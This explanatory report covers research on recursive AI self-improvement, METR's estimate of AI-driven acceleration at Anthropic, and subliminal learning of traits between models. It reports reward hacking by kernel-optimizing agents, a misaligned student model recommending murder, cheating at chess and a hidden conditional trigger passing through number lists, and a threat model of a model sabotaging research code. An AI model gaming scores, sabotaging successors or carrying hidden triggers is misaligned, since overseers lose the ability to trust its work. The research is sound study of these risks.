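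The comparison needs a common starting point. Suppose an agent raises a program's score from 60 to 70, and its successor then raises it from 70 to 75. The successor may be a worse improver, or it may have faced a harder job because the easy gains were gone. If both agents start with the program at 70 and have the same budget, the one that raises the score more is the better improver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots and other machines, requires this kind of comparison, with independent tests, for its strictest level of evidence.

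Recompiling a compiler does not help its developers find further improvements, except by saving them time if the new version runs faster. But a change to an AI agent's code or model might help the agent think of better changes.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Much of this work changes an AI model's harness, the code that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure, without changing the model itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real programs, so in 2025 the company Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia used tests instead. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system in which a language model proposes changes to an agent's code. The system tests the changed agents and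 keeps a growing library of different agents to build on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for their skill at programming, on the theory that an agent that programs better will also be better at rewriting its own code. This is plausible because an agent's harness is a program. But the score measures programming, so any gain in self-improvement has to be inferred from it.

The company Weco AI chose a measure closer to the goal. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Weco's system AIDE², which rewrites the harness of an agent that does AI research. Weco's researchers chose the tasks, which included training models, solving optimization puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses. Each version of the agent had a fixed budget per task. The agent could see one set of scores while it worked, but the system graded it on hidden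 data and kept a rewrite only if that grade rose.

The system ran without human intervention for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites. It kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. AIDE² started from a deliberately stripped-down agent, so about three fifths of its gain only brought it level with Weco's agent. Two of the seven improvements came in the first six steps, and the other five took another 79 steps.

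Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest score | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, average percentile | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecasting skill | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench, average improvement | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

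The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four. Its lead over the human-built agent on FML-Bench is well within the margin of error, and the WeatherBench 2 result comes from a single task run three times. An earlier version, from step 47, did slightly better than the final one on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, so the later rewrites didn't improve every score.

The most important changes were to how the agent chooses what to try next and how much of its history it reads. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so almost everything it tried descended from one early idea. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution. The starting agent also reread the full history of its work at each step. The final agent reads a short summary instead, which makes its instructions to the model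 up to 50 times shorter and leaves money in a fixed budget for more attempts.

### Weco's ignition test

The eight-day run did not test for recursive gain, because Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting, not the agents it improved. It used the language model Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, which they call the ignition test. They had the agent from step 47 do the rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent that had produced it. Each had 50 steps to rewrite the same starting agent, and the researchers ran each three times. The improved agent reached an average grade of 0.780, and the human-built agent 0.782.

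The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one. This could mean it was more efficient at making improvements, but the results varied so much between runs that the researchers call the test inconclusive. The improved agent had scored higher than the human-built one on all four unseen benchmarks, but being better at research tasks didn't give it a clear advantage at rewriting a research agent.

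Another possible explanation is that the tasks left little room for a difference to appear. Both averages were very close to the 0.778 that the eight-day run had reached, so the agents may have hit a limit of the tasks or of Gemini 3 Flash.

### Training a model on its own teamwork

Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS) changes both a model's instructions and its weights, the numbers a neural network learns during training. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests MASS on Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights.

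The model first writes a workflow, which is a plan for dividing a research task among several copies of itself. The copies carry out the workflow, and the model compares the result with its best so far and revises the workflow. After several attempts, the researchers train the model on records of its best runs. They remove the workflow from the instructions in these records, so the model learns to organize the work without being told how. In the next cycle, the trained model writes the workflows, carries them out, compares the results and makes the revisions.

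The researchers ran two cycles on tasks that another model, GPT-5.5, had written in finance, robotics and pharmacy. They trained the model on data from eight tasks and tested it on three others. Outside AI judges preferred the trained model's work on the test tasks to the original's 53.9 percent of the time after one cycle and 69.9 percent after two, excluding ties. Average scores also rose on four public benchmarks of research work, though at least one of the increases was within the margin of error. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score fell from 37.3 to 35.2 percent.

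Lee and colleagues also made a comparison close to the test for recursive gain. They had the original model carry out both its own workflows and those of the model after one cycle of training. The trained model's workflows gave the better result in 64 percent of comparisons. Since the same model carried out both sets, the difference came from the workflows. This is the clearest sign of recursive gain in any of these experiments, but the evidence has some weaknesses.

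The trained model had already learned from eight of the twelve tasks in the comparison. Each model had also judged its own attempts while looking for a good workflow. Training raised the model's agreement with the outside judges from 73 to 91 percent, so the trained model may have been better at recognizing good workflows as well as writing them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that MASS's results combine changes in several roles. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues found that using a stronger judge alone helped less than also using a stronger workflow writer, which suggests that writing the workflows was the harder part.

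The models had the same number of attempts at each task, but the comparison doesn't count the computing time spent on training between one model and the next. The first cycle's training alone took about 19 hours on six high-end chips.

### Models that edit their own weights

In ordinary training, a mathematical procedure calculates how to change each weight so that the model makes fewer errors. In November 2026, two groups had a model work out the changes itself and write a short program to make them.

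In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B its graded answers to math problems and access to its own weights. In each session the model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit. Many of its answers never finished, sometimes because the model had found the solution but kept repeating a sentence until it reached the length limit.

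The model's most successful edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, largely because fewer answers hit the length limit before they were finished. Fixing this specific fault is little evidence that the model could make other kinds of improvement. The results also depended on the model's size. A version with 2 billion weights made no edit, and versions with 4 and 9 billion weights edited themselves in ways that left them unable to solve any problems in tests.

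Fan and colleagues present eight sessions as a series. The model withdrew its edit in five of them, and each of the three edits it submitted was better than the one before. But every session began with the original weights, so the original model made every edit. They leave it to future work to let an edited model edit itself again.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, did take this step. In each of five rounds, the current version of Qwen3.8-27B proposed eight edits, and the system tested them on 500 hidden problems and kept the best one if it helped. The edited model then proposed the next set. The rounds gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 percentage points. On a separate set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 76.30 to 77.75 percent over the five rounds.

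The gains from round to round don't fit a constant feedback gain k. They shrank twice, jumped to seven times the previous gain and then fell to zero, which suggests that chance played a large part. Zhang and Li conclude that the edited model "remains an effective editor", but the original model might have written equally good edits in the later rounds. The later editors also had records of every earlier attempt, which could have helped even if the model had not improved. To separate these effects, Zhang and Li would have to give the original model the same records and number of attempts, and they report no such comparison.

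### Higher scores without improvement

An agent that searches for a higher score sometimes finds a way to raise it without achieving what the score was meant to measure. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Compiler developers had a milder form of the problem with the Libquantum benchmark.

Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on a kind of task that AIDE² had not used for selection. They asked agents to speed up kernels, showing them only how fast each kernel ran by itself, and then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel had appeared more than 2 percent faster by itself, but then lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed. The starting agent did this in 55 percent of 38 cases, the final agent in 32 percent, and Weco's human-built agent in 39 percent.

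The fall in the rate is encouraging because the system had not selected for it. The researchers can't say which rewrites were responsible, but whenever the model writes code, the final agent reminds it that the score will depend on hidden data. In one case, AIDE² repaired a faulty scoring program that it might instead have exploited. But nearly a third of the final agent's kernels still performed better in the test than in use.

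Hidden tests also catch less deliberate errors. Of the AIDE² rewrites that were graded but not accepted, about a quarter had beaten the current best agent on the scores the agents could see. Without the hidden data, the system might have adopted them and built later versions on them. The hidden grade is noisy, so AIDE² may still have accepted a rewrite that scored well by luck.

Repeated selection makes luck more important. Zhang and Li chose the best of eight edits in each round using the same 500 problems, which favors edits that happen to suit those problems. The total gain was 2.50 points on that set and 1.45 on the other. Even a real gain can come with losses elsewhere. *RSI-Env* (2026), which describes a system for running such experiments, reports that agents sometimes improved on the target benchmark while getting worse at other things.

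Even a fair test can stop being useful. According to *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a paper from the University of Cambridge and partners, self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can detect. The paper proposes improving the tests along with the agents. This could keep progress going, but it makes progress harder to measure because scores on new and old tests can't be compared directly.

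### How strong is the evidence for recursive gain?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Wen and colleagues, distinguishes repeated improvement from recursive improvement. It concludes that AI systems can keep useful changes and, "in limited settings", get better at producing later ones. It also finds that existing studies have not yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. MASS and the experiments on weights appeared after the survey and fit its conclusion.

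| Experiment | Who made the later improvements | Compared with the earlier improver? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE², eight-day run | Weco's human-built agent | No | Recursive gain not tested |
| AIDE², ignition test | The improved agent | Yes, three runs each | 0.780 against 0.782 |
| MASS | The trained model | Yes, with the same model carrying out the workflows | New workflows better in 64% of comparisons |
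| Fan and colleagues | The original model | No | Recursive gain not tested |
| Zhang and Li | The edited model | No | Recursive gain not tested |

*RSI-Env* gives another example of an updated system continuing to improve itself. An agent first changed its harness, which raised its score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, from 82 to 85 percent. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and used them to train its model, which raised the score to 88 percent. Because the two gains came from different kinds of change, we can't tell from them whether the agent had become better at making improvements. In other experiments with the system, a stronger AI improver did not consistently get better results. If that holds more widely, a more capable model won't necessarily be better at improving AI systems, at least not by enough to detect in experiments of this size.

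Larger experiments would be expensive. At the pace of Weco's eight-day run, the ignition test's six runs of 50 steps would take about 24 days one after another. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it would take four times as many runs, 24 in all, and more than three months. Weco could run them at the same time but would still have to pay for the computing.

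## Is AI speeding up the laboratories that build it?

AI is probably speeding up research in at least one of the laboratories that build it. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence for it from the published version. The faster pace has lasted only about a year, too short a time to tell whether it will keep rising.

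### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Experiments such as AIDE² test one agent on a limited set of tasks, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examined Anthropic's internal records and held about 15 interviews with employees to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change came from AI.

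The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this index rose before and after October 2025. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and dated those models by when most Anthropic employees could first use them, so it could see progress that public launches didn't show.

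The estimates below come from the summaries in two 2026 pieces, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
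| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the noise in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumptions about how task difficulty varies. Alternative assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

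The overall judgment also draws on evidence other than benchmarks. Most of the team settled on about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. METR gave two possible reasons why the figure for all developers was lower, at 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

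METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. But it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One told METR that staff had often not tested ideas that would take more than a day to program, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

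METR also looked for limits that might soon hold Anthropic back and found none in computing power or data, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon do so.

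### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but said that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

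The redactions matter most for the claim about AI's share. The benchmark index can show that progress sped up but not why, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80 percent figure. They also have to rely on it for the finding that no bottleneck is in sight. By contrast, anyone with a compiler's source code and a second compiler can repeat Wheeler's check and see whether the binaries match.

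METR disclosed some details that help readers judge its independence. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject.

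In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was significantly speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa writes that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was compatible with all of this, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.2.

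The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The test is whether progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Nobody can measure the pace well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether the company has met the threshold is largely a matter of judgment.

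### How much of the work does AI do?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its programs, according to the company. But the share of code a tool writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades, and people have still had to decide what the programs should do.

Amdahl's law relates the speedup of one part of a job to the speedup of the whole. Suppose researchers spend half their time programming, and AI makes that half five times as fast. Their whole job then becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.7, times as fast. Even if programming took no time, they would only get twice as much done, unless AI also helped with the other half.

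Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher could accomplish. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, the gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

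OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports a similar change at the company, whose researchers were producing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI also said it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

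The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a guide for the public on November 30. According to this guide, *Technical primer*, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI notes that "recursive self-improvement" often means automating this process completely. Anthropic has not reached that stage, though its models already help to improve their successors.

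Researchers give very different estimates of how much AI helps them. In October, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to vote in Slack polls, and their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier survey that METR (2026) ran in the spring, respondents' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. Speed usually rises more than value, perhaps because people now quickly do tasks they would not have bothered to do before.

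In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems but have become harder to run. In METR's trial from early 2025, software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) later tried to repeat the measurement and concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. It could not say by how much, because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and because it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

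### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than a factor of 2, because progress also depends on things other than their labor. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates a factor of about 10. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps, each with its own assumption.

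The first step is to separate software from hardware. A model improves when its developers train it with more computing power or use the same power more efficiently. Cotra assumes that training power kept growing at its old rate, so software must account for all the acceleration. If software supplied a share s of the earlier growth, doubling the overall rate requires software to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast, which is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

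The second step separates labor from experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, and that AI has increased the labor but not the computing power available for experiments. In the usual economic formula, the pace of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labor. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labor (2² to 3²). If labor counted for only a third, the exponent would be 3, and the range would be 8 to 27 times.

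In the third step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more labor to maintain its new pace. Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to supply that labor, so the help from AI has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the necessary factor has risen from 4–9 to about 10.

This last number is a rough judgment, as Cotra acknowledges. In the simple version of Jones's growth model, with r at 1 and software improving 2.5 times as fast as before, researchers at first need 2.5², or 6.25, times as much labor. Once software is 25 percent ahead of where the old pace would have taken it, they need 1.25² times more again, or about 10 times the original labor. Once it is at twice the level the old pace would have reached, they need 25 times the original labor.

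The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. The table repeats the first two steps for the range of speed-ups that would not surprise METR, with software supplying between half and two thirds of the earlier growth.

| Overall pace | Software progress needed | Labor needed, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 times |
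| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 times |

Cotra notes that a factor of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. This is weak support, because the calculation could have produced anything from about 2 to more than 25, and the staff poll was informal. A result at the low end of that range would be closer to METR's own survey.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold speed-up as one where the company would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead fit four hours of work into every hour, at everything from programming to meetings. The essay called it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.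 If Cotra is right, the gain had passed fourfold by the autumn.

The second step faces a more specific objection. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but experiments are a separate use. Tadepalli estimates that counting the growth in computing power for experiments reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

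Readers can check the argument with an equation Tadepalli uses, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both double, progress doubles, and labor accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. AI's share is then 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent. If experiments grow as fast as labor, researchers need only 2 to 3 times as much of each, instead of 4 to 9 times the labor.

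Tadepalli infers the expansion from what a company would want to do, so the objection is only as strong as that inference. One could also credit AI with the extra experiments, since nobody would have paid for them without more productive researchers. But separating AI's contribution from that of extra spending on computers matters for the future, because a company can't keep raising that spending as easily as it can run a better model.

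### Feedback, a better tool or a benchmark effect?

Nothing comparable to Anthropic's acceleration has happened in compiler optimization. In most measurements, compiled code has improved by about 1 to 5 percent a year, and there is no recorded case of this pace doubling within a year across a wide range of programs and staying doubled. The closest case is GCC 15's 11 percent gain on floating-point programs, roughly three times the rate in Proebsting's law, but that was a single release.

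This compares changes in pace, because a point on an AI index and a percentage of program speed have no common unit. It suggests that whatever is happening at Anthropic is stronger than the effect compilers had on their developers' work, though a short burst of progress can have several causes.

Some of the apparent acceleration could come from the benchmarks. Anthropic's models score increasingly close to the maximum on many tests, so the differences between the newest ones are hard to measure. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly in the earlier period. Compiler developers learned from the Libquantum benchmark how misleading one test can be, though an index built from many benchmarks is less vulnerable to this. METR's evidence is still strongest for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on open-ended work may have been slower.

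The acceleration could also be a one-time gain from a better tool. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that this fits the publicly released models fairly well. Their progress jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos but otherwise continued at the old pace. The newer internal models don't fit, because their scores also lie above the old trend. METR likewise found that these models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

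Even a lasting change in pace can come from something other than feedback. Epoch AI had earlier found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models were a new method, and other new methods may have contributed to the acceleration at Anthropic, especially in late 2025, when METR thinks factors other than AI were probably important.

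If the feedback lasted, progress would keep accelerating, because each better AI model would speed up work on the next. Jones's model suggests a way to distinguish this from a one-time gain. If AI made researchers, say, five times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up at first, then slow toward its old rate as the easier ideas ran out. AI's help would have to keep growing for the pace to stay doubled for several years, and grow even faster for it to double again.

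METR's data give one rate before October 2025 and another after it, which is enough to show a change but not a continuing rise. The data also can't show whether r is above 1. That condition applies to AI researchers working on a fixed stock of computers, but Anthropic's computing power was growing. Even if r is below 1, progress can speed up for a while as AI takes over more of the work.

Skeptics therefore still have a reasonable case. Naam's argument about rising costs still applies. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher whose prediction Mowshowitz cites, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Someone convinced by that forecast could accept everything METR published and still favor a figure nearer 1.3 than 2. The strongest evidence for a higher figure may be in what Anthropic withheld.

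### Forecasts for 2027 and after

Mowshowitz says METR's findings led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, and puts the current pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Cotra thinks the findings point to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected, including the AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, considers superhuman AI by 2027 increasingly plausible and cites a recent update from the AI Futures Project.

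Cotra and Mowshowitz base these judgments on METR's report, so the judgments don't independently confirm the speed-up. The earliest dates also depend on the gains continuing to compound, which one year of data can't establish.

Simple extensions of recent trends also point to 2027 or soon after. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

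Linch also argues that even a one-time doubling of the pace could bring AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field as early as 2028 or 2029. This follows only if existing trends reach that level at all. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would make four years' worth of its earlier progress by the autumn of 2028, even with no further feedback, so the cause of the acceleration may matter less for the next two years than for the longer run.

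## Can flaws pass from one AI model to its successors?

In experiments, flaws have passed from one AI model to another through training data that showed no trace of them. The flaws are usually weaker in the second model, and they usually transfer most strongly when both models were made by further training the same base model. Developers have no check for AI models as conclusive as diverse double-compiling is for compilers. They rely mostly on audits, which find some deliberately introduced flaws and miss others.

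### How one model shapes the next

A compiler shapes its successor only by translating the successor's source code, but an AI model can shape its successor in four ways: it can write text for the new model to learn from, grade the new model's answers, write code for the training system, and influence which experiments researchers run.

Developers already use the first three routes. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code and help assess newly trained models. Language models also filter training text and label which answers are better, as *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes. The fourth route is less developed, because people still set the research priorities.

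Treutlein and colleagues' worst case is a model that deliberately puts bugs into research code or designs bad experiments to make the next model less safe. Such bugs can be hard to notice, but people can at least read the code, whereas a flaw that passes through training data may not be visible in anything people can read.

### Owls in lists of numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud of Anthropic, Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI and several colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study the following April. They told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers. Then they trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without telling it anything about the animal.

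According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher model's favorite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for control students, whose teacher had no favorite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

In another experiment the teacher was misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers would not want. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but the student still gave harmful answers. When someone told it "I've had enough of my husband," it recommended murder. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* quotes the researchers' warning that a misaligned model's data might pass the problem to later versions, even if developers remove every overt sign of it.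 Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, thought that at the largest AI companies this was more likely to happen by accident than through misuse.

Other groups have reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to the details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of changing all its weights. They got the strongest transfer with medium-sized add-ons, and none when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions given with each question. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when given the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 13 percent when given none.

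Feng and colleagues found that the comparison of sizes was flawed because small add-ons need larger training steps than big ones. When they tuned the steps for each size, the effect was strongest with the smallest add-ons. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time. A student whose weights could all change did so 3 percent of the time and needed far more data to pick up the preference. The effect is therefore not limited to LoRA, though Nief and colleagues were right that it can disappear when the settings change.

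In experiments by Feng and colleagues, keeping a student model close to its starting point strengthened the transfer of unrelated traits. They had expected it to protect the student from picking up those traits. Developers therefore can't assume that limiting how much a model can change will make it inherit less.

### Skills and cheating

A liking for owls is easy to produce with a one-line instruction, so its transfer is weak evidence about more complicated traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, which the original model did correctly only 27.3 percent of the time. The teacher then answered ordinary requests unrelated to counting. A student trained on those answers counted correctly 44.1 percent of the time, and 59.8 percent in a second version of the experiment. A control student, trained on the original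 model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6 percent.

Another experiment tested whether a tendency to cheat could pass from teacher to student. The teacher played chess against a program that it could beat only by cheating, and tried to cheat in nearly every game. Its three students, which had trained only on its number lists, cheated in 58.3 percent of games on average, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for control students. Each student played only 64 games, but all three cheated at similar rates.

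Thompson's altered compiler misbehaved only when it compiled certain programs. Dubiński and colleagues found that this kind of conditional behavior can also pass, at least in part, from one model to another through lists of numbers. Their teacher model answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. The student models did so for 23.5 percent of such questions and for none of the others.

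These results show that complex traits can pass from one model to another, but not how often this happens in practice. In the chess test and the main French test, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next number, which carry more information than the numbers it chose. Developers also train models this way, but usually on much larger and more varied datasets.

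### Why a shared base matters

Subliminal learning resembles a flaw in a compiler's binary because people can inspect everything that passes between the two generations and find nothing wrong. The flaw is in the model's weights, much as Thompson's was in the binary. His harmless example of the vertical tab is an even closer parallel. The compiler's source no longer contains the tab's character code because the older binary supplies it. Likewise, the number lists don't mention owls, so something in the student has to supply the connection.

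Researchers disagree about what that is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) links each trait to a pattern of numbers that brings out the trait when researchers add it to the model's internal activity. A model's own pattern reliably made its trait-influenced writing easier to predict, while another model's pattern did so less reliably. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a teacher's preference shifts the numbers it generates in an essentially random way that depends on its starting weights, so only a student with similar weights could recover the preference from the shift.

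In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student models must share. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
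|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but without it the effect is much weaker and less common. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer when they trained a model with a different base on their letter-counting teacher's answers. The model scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control, although it reached 80.9 percent when they taught it directly to count letters.

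This resembles DDC's need for a second compiler with a separate history. A developer worried about inherited traits would do better to take training data from a model with a different base, though a separate history can be hard to confirm. Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models, released as having different starting weights, had started from the same ones, so the researchers had to train their own models.

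Grading seems to be an exception. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote its own text, the teacher supplied probabilities for each next word, and preferences passed between different models about as readily as between copies of the same one. But the teacher's probabilities covered every word, including the names of animals. When the researchers left those names out, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one with different starting weights. In that pair, at least, anyone who looked at the probabilities could have seen the signal.

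Subliminal learning also copies a flaw less exactly than Thompson's attack did. His compiler reproduced its alterations exactly, so they could last forever. The chess students picked up only about 53 percent of the difference between the original model and the teacher, since (58.3 − 10.9)/(100 − 10.9) ≈ 0.53. If every later generation kept the same share, the fourth would cheat in about 18 percent of games, not far above the original model's 10.9 percent. Dubiński and colleagues trained only one generation, so this is just an illustration, but it suggests that an inherited trait would fade over several generations unless something in training kept renewing it.

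### Cheating on tests can spread

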